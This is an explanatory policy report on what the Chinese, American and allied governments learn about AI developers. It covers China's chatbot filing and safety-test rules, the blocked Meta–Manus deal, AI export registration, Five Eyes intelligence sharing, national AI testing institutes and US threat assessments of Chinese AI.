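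Companies can reduce the risk by watching for suspicious conduct by anyone, such as large downloads or repeated visits to restricted rooms. Feith also emphasises conduct, access and undisclosed affiliations, and says security measures should protect civil liberties. A check aimed at Chinese-educated staff would probably have missed Alfozan, who is Saudi. OpenAI found the recorder during a routine inspection of the room.

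## How the Chinese state monitors its own developers

The Chinese government has much more legal power over DeepSeek than the US government has over OpenAI. It can inspect a public AI service, stop engineers from travelling and reverse a company's sale to foreigners. But its regular reporting rules mostly concern the content chatbots produce for the public, and produce little information about what a model can do. The public evidence comes from published rules, official counts and press reports that often rely on unnamed sources. Outsiders know very little about what China's security agencies learn in secret.

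### The two filings

Most companies that offer a chatbot to the Chinese public have to file twice with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet. The first filing describes the algorithm. Since March 2022, companies have had to file recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and assess their security, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun. In January 2023, the government extended this requirement to companies that generate text, sound or images, and to the firms that supply their technology.

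The second filing is based on the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven agencies issued and which took effect that August. The measures use the same test of influence over public opinion, which is broad enough to cover almost any consumer chatbot. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, companies send the algorithm filing to the CAC's national office and the generative AI filing to a provincial one.

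Companies submit more information than the public registry shows. In 2022 Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, read the algorithm registry's user manual and found that companies had to describe their training data and complete a security self-assessment, which the CAC does not publish. For the generative AI filing, companies also submit a safety report, their user agreement, their data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and their test questions. Provincial officials review the application before the national office decides whether to list the service.

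*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, which a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024, sets numerical pass marks for the safety test. It covers training data, the model and the company's safety measures, and lists 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and breach of privacy. The company must write at least 2,000 questions about these risks, put at least 1,000 of them to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

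A sample of 1,000 questions gives a fairly precise result. If a model answers acceptably 90% of the time, the measured rate will usually fall within

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about two percentage points, of the true one. But officials can't learn from it how capable the model is. A model that can break into a company's network and one that can barely write a program could both score 93%, and a better keyword filter could raise the score without any change to the model.

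The company also prepares its own questions, which may be easier than the CAC's. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials had run batches of their own questions on models at ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot. Using officials' questions makes the results harder to manipulate, but many of those questions were about politics too.

The number of generative AI services that had completed filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). DeepSeek was on the list by March 2025 (China Daily, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025). The total reached 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 796 by 28 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace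 Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, 2026). The CAC listed another 72 for March and April, bringing the total to 868.

The CAC added 446 services in 2025, or almost two per working day. Provincial offices share the work and can spend longer on important developers, but at that rate few services can have had a thorough technical examination. Products built on someone else's filed model need only a local registration, so the national office may know little about them.

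### What the filings leave out

Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer could therefore train a model and let its own researchers use it for a year without filing anything. The measures cover access through a programming interface but don't mention publishing a model's weights. A company that only posted weights for download might fall outside them, though most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot.

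Inspectors can ask for much more than the forms contain. Under Article 19, a company that offers a public service must explain, on request, where its training data came from, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works. It must also give inspectors technical help, and the inspectors must keep its commercial secrets confidential. No US federal agency has an equivalent general power over AI developers. The article covers inspections of services, so a company could argue that it doesn't apply to an unreleased model, though few companies would want to dispute this with the CAC.

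Developers also have to report illegal content and users who break the law. The authorities probably learn more from these reports about a chatbot's users than about the model.

### Shareholders, party committees and public money

State investors can get information that regulators don't ask for. In 2021 a fund linked to the CAC bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A director can read board papers on budgets and strategy, though these may contain little about training methods. State-owned funds from several cities have invested in Zhipu. DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund co-founded by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, so in its early years DeepSeek had no state shareholder that could ask for its papers.

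The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with three or more party members, and Chinese company law requires firms to support that organisation's activities. Members can tell party superiors about staff, morale and political problems. There is no public evidence that they send technical reports, and a party secretary from the personnel department might not understand the results of a training run.

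Subsidy claims also give officials information about developers. Shanghai's industry and technology commission offers vouchers for renting computing power, using other companies' models and buying training data (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). Developers can apply for the computing vouchers themselves or through a supplier on the city's computing platform. Officials who check the claims can see what an applicant rented and from whom. But the vouchers exclude computing power rented from affiliated companies, so the claims omit much of what a large group like Alibaba uses. An applicant also has reason to describe ordinary software work as model development.

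City governments also collect usage figures. In January 2026, the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reported 746 million daily calls to the city's leading models and 1.439 billion registered users. The number of registered users is larger than China's population, so it must count many people more than once or include foreign users, which makes it a poor measure of adoption.

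Leaders can question founders directly. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting on 20 January 2025, the day the company released its R1 model, and President Xi Jinping met him and other business leaders the following month. A founder seeking official support may promise more than his engineers can deliver. Xi's advisers could follow up with detailed questions in private, but there is no public record of whether they did.

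### The National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Other articles allow intelligence agencies to request help and, with approval, to question people and read files. An officer could use these powers to demand a developer's internal test scores, and the company could not realistically refuse.

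Article 11 of the law describes the agencies' task as collecting intelligence on foreign organisations and people who endanger China's security, or on Chinese people who work with them. This would easily cover an investigation of a suspected American spy at Moonshot. The law was not designed for routine supervision of companies, and a yearly survey of Moonshot's progress would fall outside Article 11, although no independent court would be likely to stop it.

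Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law and founder of China Law Translate, has argued that foreigners put too much weight on the law, since the authorities have other ways to make companies cooperate. If he is right, the law's text is weak evidence of how often officials ask AI developers for information. The lack of public examples is also only weak evidence that such requests are rare, because companies would have to keep them secret.

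### Travel limits

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring some AI founders, researchers and executives at private companies to get approval before going abroad. They included staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' version of the report, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Some engineers already had to report their foreign trips but didn't need permission. In March 2025 officials had also advised AI executives to avoid the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

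The government then widened the travel rules. On 15 September it announced exit bans for citizens it considers a danger to industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips (relayed in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій*, 2026).

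These travel controls give Beijing information as well as help prevent leaks. Agencies choose whom to restrict by their importance to the country, regardless of seniority, so someone has to identify the most important engineers at each company. Travel requests also show whom an engineer plans to meet and when. But companies could keep a key researcher off the list by understating the importance of her work, and ambitious engineers now have a reason to leave China before they become important enough to need permission.

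### Meta's purchase of Manus

The government has shown that it can undo a deal even after the buyer has paid. Manus sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding or market research with little supervision. The company began in China but moved its headquarters to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for $2 billion.

Several Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in January, and in March the authorities stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, banned the purchase in a one-line statement that gave no reasons. Lim (2026), in *Beijing blocks US$2 billion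 sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta*, reported that Beijing feared losing promising AI companies and their staff to the United States.

Meta maintained that the deal was lawful (Los Angeles Times, *China blocks Meta's AI startup deal*, 2026), but it complied. By June it had cut its operational and data links with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). In August Manus announced that it would operate independently again (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026) and would delete some user data on the 24th (Stanciuc, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*, 2026).

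A review like this lets officials demand contracts, ownership records and details of where engineers wrote the software. Where Manus's engineers worked was disputed. Meta said most of Manus's employees were in Singapore, while IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites a New York Times report that its development teams were in Beijing and Wuhan. The order came after the purchase had closed, so officials either noticed the problem late or waited to act.

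Beijing has since tried to intervene earlier. IBTimes UK, citing another outlet, reports that Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance must now get approval before accepting American investment. Their applications would probably show the state their finances and plans, which investors normally see first.

### Registration before export

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls are still a draft, but companies must already register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad or come under foreign control. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) reports that the registration form covers the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, purpose and estimated value. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Beijing is "creating a better dataset" to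 decide what to license, and finds no earlier case of draft controls that came with interim registration.

The draft uses measures of scale and capability, unlike the content tests of 2023. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a model's core technology could be restricted if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's leaders. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, defines the world's leaders as the global top ten on measures such as performance, use and safety.

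The calculation threshold is the same as the one in Biden's revoked reporting order, but for many Chinese models the parameter count would matter more. These models use only some of their parameters for each token, the word or fragment of a word that they process at one time. A common approximation for training is

calculations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. That is less than a tenth of the threshold, but the model would still qualify because of its size.

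Regulators would also need to know about training data. The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and restrict exports of many trained on "important data". One exemption applies when important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the company meets other conditions. Officials can't check that share without detailed records of the training data.

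By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for publishing their technology, according to a state-media account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The same account says selling access to a model over the internet will not count as an export. A developer in China could therefore sell foreign customers online access to a model without registering it, and would not have to register its best model if it kept that model entirely in-house.

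The proposed export ban may also encourage companies to share less. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. If the companies keep stronger versions for their own use, Chinese regulators will face the same problem as foreign testers.

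### How much Beijing sees

An incident in September 2026 is the best public evidence of a gap in the state's knowledge. On 10 September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of misusing Claude. It said DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, including some that contained police records and footage from cameras near military sites. DeepSeek passed on over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*.

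The CAC then summoned all seven companies and sent officials to question executives and staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026), which cites The Information. The CAC supervised both companies' chatbots. Yet if Anthropic's account is accurate, the regulator apparently learned from an American company's public report that sensitive Chinese data was going abroad. The most likely explanation seems to be that officials hadn't noticed, since they would have had a strong reason to stop a leak of military and police data immediately. But another agency may have known and kept quiet, or the CAC may have suspected the leak and acted only once it became embarrassing.

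Other records show that parts of the government hold useful technical information. In November Bloomberg found filings with Beijing regulators recording contracts Moonshot signed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* values them at 432 million yuan, or 13.5 million per server. The documents placed the servers in China, where US rules forbid selling them without a licence. Moonshot disputed the documents' accuracy, and its name disappeared from them after Bloomberg asked for comment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's China Spy Fallout Deepens*.

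At the usual eight chips per server, the contracts would cover 256 chips, a small fraction of what a frontier developer needs. The contracts also don't show that anyone responsible for AI policy had read the filings. Article 16 of the 2023 measures divides supervision among departments for the internet, planning, education, science, industry, policing, broadcasting and publishing. The commerce ministry handles exports, and the Ministry of State Security has its own sources. Each may have part of the information, and ministries that compete for influence have reason to withhold what they know from one another.

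Companies differ in how close they stay to officials. Zhipu accepted state investors, while Manus moved to Singapore, which Chinese officials call "Singapore washing" when companies do it to escape scrutiny. No one has identified a central plan behind DeepSeek's rise. Its private backer, High-Flyer, bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the US restricted their sale in 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met the premier weeks after the company's V3 model attracted attention abroad, which suggests that leaders courted him because of a success they had not organised. Local officials could still have monitored DeepSeek closely, even though its funding was private.

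Beijing probably has good information on developers' owners, staff, public products and political compliance. It can also get almost any specific fact that an official knows to ask for. There is much less evidence that it regularly measures how capable unreleased models are. That could change. According to Ding and Anderson, an NDRC official said in November that China was speeding up new safety standards and wanted security measures built in during development.

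### What Washington and Beijing each receive

The two governments are strong in different areas. The table covers only their regular, publicly known channels, so it leaves out espionage and private conversations.

| Information | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Voluntary tests, mainly of hacking | No published general duty to test |
| Content of chatbot answers | No routine review | Safety assessment with pass marks |
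| Training data and methods | Whatever developers volunteer | Summaries in filings; explanations to inspectors |
| Computing power | Company accounts and voluntary answers | Subsidy claims, some contracts, export registration |
| Staff and foreign travel | Individual investigations with a legal basis | Travel approvals; party organisations |
| Foreign investment | Reviews of some foreign purchases | Security reviews; approval of some US investment |
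| Share of research done by AI | No federal reporting duty | No published reporting duty |

American officials probably know more about the hacking abilities of their country's best models than Chinese officials know about theirs, because the NSA and CAISI have run the American models. Chinese officials know more about who works on each model and can more easily prevent those people from leaving. A Chinese developer that admits a problem may lose its licence to operate or have its founders barred from travelling, so it has stronger reasons than an American developer to tell inspectors as little as possible. An American developer can decline to explain its training data, but it can admit a problem more safely because it can sue the government or complain to the press.

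Neither government routinely learns how much of its research a developer has automated, though a Chinese regulator could order the company to answer.

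## Sharing among the Five Eyes and other allies

The United States shares more intelligence with its partners in the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) than with any other countries. British analysts can probably read a Chinese developer's test scores if the NSA intercepts them, but British testers may have to wait for permission to examine a San Francisco developer's new model.

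### How the alliance shares

The Five Eyes alliance grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War, when the US Army and Navy each built ties with Britain and the Dominions, according to an NSA history reproduced by The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents. Britain and the United States made the arrangement permanent in March 1946 with a secret agreement now known as UKUSA. The agreement is still the foundation of their signals intelligence cooperation, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to Statewatch's *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time*.

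Under the agreement, the two governments exchange what they collect from foreign communications, from raw traffic to decrypted and translated messages. Either can ask to exclude something, but the other has to agree, so sharing is the default for signals intelligence. No comparable public rule covers human intelligence, which agencies share case by case. They can mark a report "NOFORN", which bars foreign nationals from reading it, or list the countries whose officials may read it. A country that receives a report normally needs the originator's consent to pass it on.

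Suppose the NSA intercepts a message giving the scores of an unreleased Moonshot model. Under the 1946 UKUSA agreement, GCHQ should receive it unless the two sides have agreed an exception. If a CIA source inside Moonshot reports the same scores, the CIA may send the UK a summary or nothing at all. If OpenAI gives the NSA scores for its own unreleased model, the agreement doesn't require the NSA to share them, because they did not come from foreign communications. OpenAI would also expect the NSA to keep them confidential.

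The Five Eyes alliance is poorly suited to gathering intelligence on AI developers. Its members used to gain from pooling because each could intercept signals that the others could not, whereas most of the leading AI developers are in one member country, the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.

The other four members can't easily make up for this by spying, since members have long avoided targeting one another and a British break-in at OpenAI would put the whole intelligence exchange at risk. The NSA also can't get around American law by asking GCHQ to spy for it, because Executive Order 12333 forbids US agencies from asking anyone else to do what the order prohibits the agencies themselves from doing.

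### Joint warnings

The heads of the five countries' security services first appeared together in public in October 2023, in Palo Alto, California, according to *Five Eyes summit promotes secure innovation*, published by New Zealand's security service (NZSIS). The FBI hosted the meeting to discuss threats to AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology with business leaders and academics, GovConExec's *US Launches Emerging Technology Summit With Five Eyes Partners* reports. The chiefs warned of a "sharp rise" in hostile states' attempts to steal intellectual property and offered companies five principles for protecting themselves, according to The Record's *Five Eyes intelligence chiefs warn of ‘sharp rise’ in commercial espionage*. They had presumably compared cases beforehand, but the meeting was about protecting their own countries' companies, so it is poor evidence of what they share about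 Chinese companies.

Their cyber agencies have also given joint advice on securing AI systems, which they can do without revealing anything they have learned by spying. In November 2023, agencies from 18 countries, including all of the Five Eyes and Japan, endorsed guidelines for developers that Britain and the United States had taken the lead in writing. The following April, the NSA and its partners in the other Five Eyes countries advised organisations on running AI models safely, for instance by restricting access to the weights.

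On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber-defence agencies (two American and one from each of the other Five Eyes countries) sent business leaders a more alarming message. They said frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both hacking and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the NSA published on its website.

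The signatories gave no evidence or probability for the timeline, and they did not name a model, a test or a rival country. They also did not make clear what would happen within months. They may have meant that developers would finish stronger models or that criminals would get hold of existing ones.

Some news reports added specific claims that the statement does not contain. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* said the agencies expected the hacking abilities of the leading American models to become broadly available to the public within the year. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, citing the Guardian, said models capable of taking down governments were months away. The signatories never defined the event they were forecasting, so nobody can check whether their forecast came true.

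Officials later told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that China and Japan had approached the frontier faster than intelligence agencies had expected. That helps explain the urgency, but the Japanese example, Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra, is weak. The system switches between publicly available models and relies on American developers' work, so it does not show that a Japanese company can train a frontier model itself.

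CyberScoop points out that outside experts had been giving similar warnings for months, so the statement does not show that the agencies knew more than the public, though they may have had secret evidence that they could not publish. The six signatures cannot be counted as six separate confirmations either, since the agencies may all have relied on the same tests. The practical advice is easier to defend, because installing security updates faster and replacing unsupported systems would be sensible even if the forecast were wrong. The signatories acknowledged that these measures "are not new".

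The five countries' home affairs and security ministers discussed AI again in Sydney that August. They promised in their communiqué (Five Country Ministerial, 2026) to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models". They also discussed which features of a model might call for government scrutiny, and shared lessons from national exercises simulating AI emergencies. They did not say who would get access to the models or how soon. Six days after the meeting, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI.

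### The AI institutes

Governments also share what they learn about AI through their testing institutes. Britain and the United States signed a partnership in April 2024, and their institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year. Two teams testing the same model can catch each other's mistakes. If one finds that the model can exploit a flaw and the other doesn't, they can compare prompts, tools and time limits to find out why. The two institutes still work together, and in 2026 they reported on Moonshot's Kimi K3.

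A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It included every Five Eyes country except New Zealand, along with the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The new name may have helped to keep the Trump administration involved by emphasising technical work, but this is an inference.

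The network is better suited to sharing methods than secrets, because the Five Eyes do not routinely share classified intelligence with some of its members. Members can share a test's design without revealing any company's results. They can then measure released models in similar ways, which makes their findings easier to compare.

Newer bilateral agreements go further. In May 2026, Britain and Australia agreed to share information on frontier models' capabilities and to allow staff exchanges between their institutes, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The department says a similar agreement between Australia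 and Canada covers information on AI risks and evaluations.

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October. They plan regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). This is the clearest public link between the institutes and the Five Eyes alliance. If the plan works, Canadian officials could read the results of a British test of a Chinese model alongside secret reports on the company that made it. But the two governments have only promised to explore joint tests and staff exchanges.

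### Documented and presumed sharing

The public record is strongest on tests and policy, and weakest on spying.

| Information | Public evidence that the five share it |
|---|---|
| Tests of models by AI institutes | Published joint British and American reports |
| Lessons from AI emergency exercises | Ministers' 2026 communiqué |
| Warnings about cyber threats | Agencies say they share them; few details |
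| Intercepts about Chinese developers | None specific to AI; presumed from the 1946 rule |
| Agents' reports on Chinese developers | None; sharing would be case by case |
| NSA's classified tests of American models | None |

The NSA and GCHQ very likely exchange intercepts about Chinese AI, given their standing agreement and the priority both governments give to China. It is much harder to guess how much the NSA tells Britain about its tests of American models. The public record is consistent with a British minister getting a full briefing, a one-line warning or nothing.

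### What Britain and the United States contribute

Britain's most distinctive contribution is probably UK AISI, which publishes more about its methods than the NSA does. Britain's technology secretary said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that many other governments wanted to learn from UK AISI's work after it showed in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses. UK AISI also measures how far Chinese models trail American ones and, unlike the US Commerce Department, has no interest in promoting American products.

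GCHQ shares intercepted communications with its allies. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that it collected data from undersea cables landing in Britain and gave the NSA access to much of it. Some of that data could concern Chinese AI developers, but the documents are too old to be evidence about today's companies.

The United States contributes a much larger collection system than Britain does. The developers are also based there, and the US government can influence them through contracts and export controls. Britain has no comparable influence, so it depends on the goodwill of the developers and the US government. Its testing expertise could also decline if it lost access to new models, because testers need to know what the best models can do to design tests that are hard enough.

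Losing access to the newest American models could also distort Britain's view of Chinese AI. Suppose the best American model is eight months ahead of a Chinese one, but only three months ahead of the newest American model that British testers can run. British testers would measure a Chinese lag of five months, while American testers would measure eight. The allies could then disagree about China only because Britain had compared the Chinese model with an older American one.

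### Limits on foreign nationals

This became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). The ban covered close allies too. Downing Street lobbied for a British exemption, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). The Australian government had received access to an earlier version of one of the models only a week before the ban, according to *Five Eyes Alliance Declares AI Is the Best Way to Combat Increasingly* (Sydney Criminal Lawyers).

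US intelligence agencies had early access to both models, The Decoder reports. When the Five Eyes issued their warning ten days after the ban, citizens of the other four countries were not allowed to use the models. British officials could draw on UK AISI's April tests, and the NSA may have briefed all four allies. But if the allies relied mainly on American briefings, they had little chance to check what they were told.

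A ban based on nationality can also disrupt work inside the United States. This one applied even to foreign employees of American AI companies, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays a Financial Times report. Under such a rule, a British scientist with a security clearance would still need an exemption to take part in a joint test in Washington.

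Limiting a powerful hacking model to a small group at first leaves fewer places from which someone could steal it, and gives American officials the time they want to repair their own systems. But British and American banks often run the same software, so a flaw that British testers find can help protect both. A temporary exemption for cleared staff at named allied institutes would preserve most of that benefit with little added risk. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme. It could include such an exemption.

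Losing access to Mythos 5.1 in September worried British officials again. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. According to Minval Politika, some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, which fits the White House request that Politico reported. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

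The British government's longer-term plan is to gain some bargaining power. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* quotes a minister, Baroness Lloyd, telling the House of Lords that Britain wanted to offer "technologies that no one else can do without". Developing them will take years, so the plan won't help testers who need access to a model next month.

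### Political quarrels

Members sometimes withhold intelligence over disagreements that have nothing to do with AI. In 1985 the United States cut back the intelligence it gave New Zealand after a dispute over visits by nuclear-armed ships. CBS News reported in August 2025 that the American intelligence director had ordered agencies not to share material on the Russia-Ukraine peace talks with the other four members. That November, CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because its officials thought American strikes on them were illegal. The US secretary of state disputed the report.

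In the two recent cases, the restriction reportedly covered one subject while other sharing continued. The United States could restrict intelligence on AI in the same way, for example by withholding reports on Chinese companies during trade talks, but there is no public evidence that it has.

The members also disagree about policy. In September 2026, Australia and Canada signed a call for controls on frontier models with 18 other countries and the EU, but Britain did not, as Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes. A government that wants to restrict a technology may ask its agencies different questions from one that wants to sell it, even if both receive the same raw intelligence.

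### Japan and the Netherlands

Companies outside the Five Eyes hold some of the most useful information about Chinese computing power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron supply other essential equipment. Their sales records show what Chinese chipmakers have bought. Engineers who service the machines may also know how many are working, which would help analysts estimate how many AI chips China can make.

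Japan and the Netherlands do not belong to the 1946 UKUSA agreement, so their agencies decide what to share with each ally. Both governments have cooperated with American export controls, for which officials need some information about buyers, but it is not public how much of that information they pass to intelligence agencies. A Japanese law in force since May 2025 made classified exchanges easier by extending security clearances to people who handle sensitive economic information. Dutch cooperation may have become harder, since the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant in October 2025 that they had become more careful about what they shared with the United States.

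Usher and colleagues wanted American agencies to replace their "hub-and-spoke" partnerships, in which Washington deals with each ally separately, with networks of allies. Dutch and Japanese analysts, for example, could then directly compare sales of equipment for making AI chips. A purchase in one country might make sense only alongside a purchase in the other. But each government would reveal its companies' customers to a country competing for the same business. They could reduce that risk by exchanging only totals and equipment types, and naming buyers only when both had noticed something suspicious.

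In November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed to explore exchanging knowledge of advanced AI systems' capabilities and risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. UK AISI can share its own findings under such an agreement, but it would normally need American consent to include anything from a US intelligence report.

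## What published intelligence assessments have said about foreign AI progress

US intelligence agencies keep most of their conclusions about Chinese developers secret, but every spring the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes an unclassified Annual Threat Assessment under a law Congress passed in 2020. The 2023 to 2026 editions are the best public record of the agencies' joint view of Chinese AI. In the 2026 edition, the agencies rank China second to the United States, but they don't say in any of the editions how far behind it is.

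### How the agencies express probability

A 2015 directive on analytic standards tells US analysts what percentages each probability word stands for. British analysts use a similar scale.

| US wording | Probability | Nearest British wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
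| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probably | 55–80% | Likely, probably | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certainly | 95–99% | Almost certainly | 95–100% |

Some of these phrases can mislead ordinary readers. In British assessments, a "realistic possibility" means only slightly less than an even chance, though it may sound more remote. American analysts can call an event "unlikely" while giving it a 45% chance.

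Analysts state their confidence separately from likelihood, so an analyst with a single good but unconfirmed source might call an event likely and add that she has low confidence in that judgement. The US directive also requires analysts to distinguish facts from judgements, so a sentence with no probability word should state a fact, though the published assessments do not follow this strictly.

### Four editions compared

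The 2023 edition of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* had one line on Chinese AI in its China chapter, at the end of a passage on influence operations. The 2024 edition listed AI among Beijing's priorities and described the Chinese army's research. The 2025 edition had the most on Chinese AI, a full paragraph. The 2026 edition gave AI its own section, but only two sentences there are mainly about China.

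| Edition | Main claims about Chinese AI | Probability words | Measurable content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | China is "rapidly expanding and improving" its AI, which may spread abroad | "Could", for the spread abroad | None on AI; China's share of world chip-making capacity forecast to reach 18% in 2025 |
| 2024 | AI is a state priority; the army is researching it for missile guidance, finding targets and autonomous systems | None | A state company's plan to put at least $13.7 billion into AI and other industries; 40% of 28-nanometre chips by 2025 |
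| 2025 | China has a strategy to displace the US as the most influential AI power by 2030; generative AI is booming; the army plans to use language models for deception | "Almost certainly", for the strategy; "probably", for the army's plans | The 2030 date; 39.3% of world capacity for older chips |
| 2026 | China is "the most capable competitor", aims to lead by 2030 and is spreading AI use at scale | "Likely", only for efforts to depend less on the US | The 2030 date |

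The strongest probability term in the table, "almost certainly", describes an aim Beijing had already announced. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The agencies added their judgement that the strategy was designed to displace the United States. In 2026 they dropped "almost certainly" and stated the aim as a fact. This may reflect greater confidence, or just an edit to shorten the sentence.

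The description "most capable competitor" is not very informative, because it would be true whether Chinese developers trailed American ones by a week or by five years, as long as no third country was closer.

AI became more prominent in the 2026 ODNI threat assessment. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) lists "technological challenges" as one of the document's three main parts. But the 2026 edition left out the previous year's remarks on the boom in Chinese models and the Chinese army's plans for language models, as well as its figures on chip-making, so readers could check less of it.

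Old information does not explain this. The 2023 edition came out on 8 March, seven weeks after the cut-off date for its information (ODNI, 2023), and the 2024 edition also took seven weeks (ODNI, 2024). The 2025 edition came out a week after its cut-off, based on the release date in The Edge Malaysia's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say* (2025). The 2026 edition took four days.

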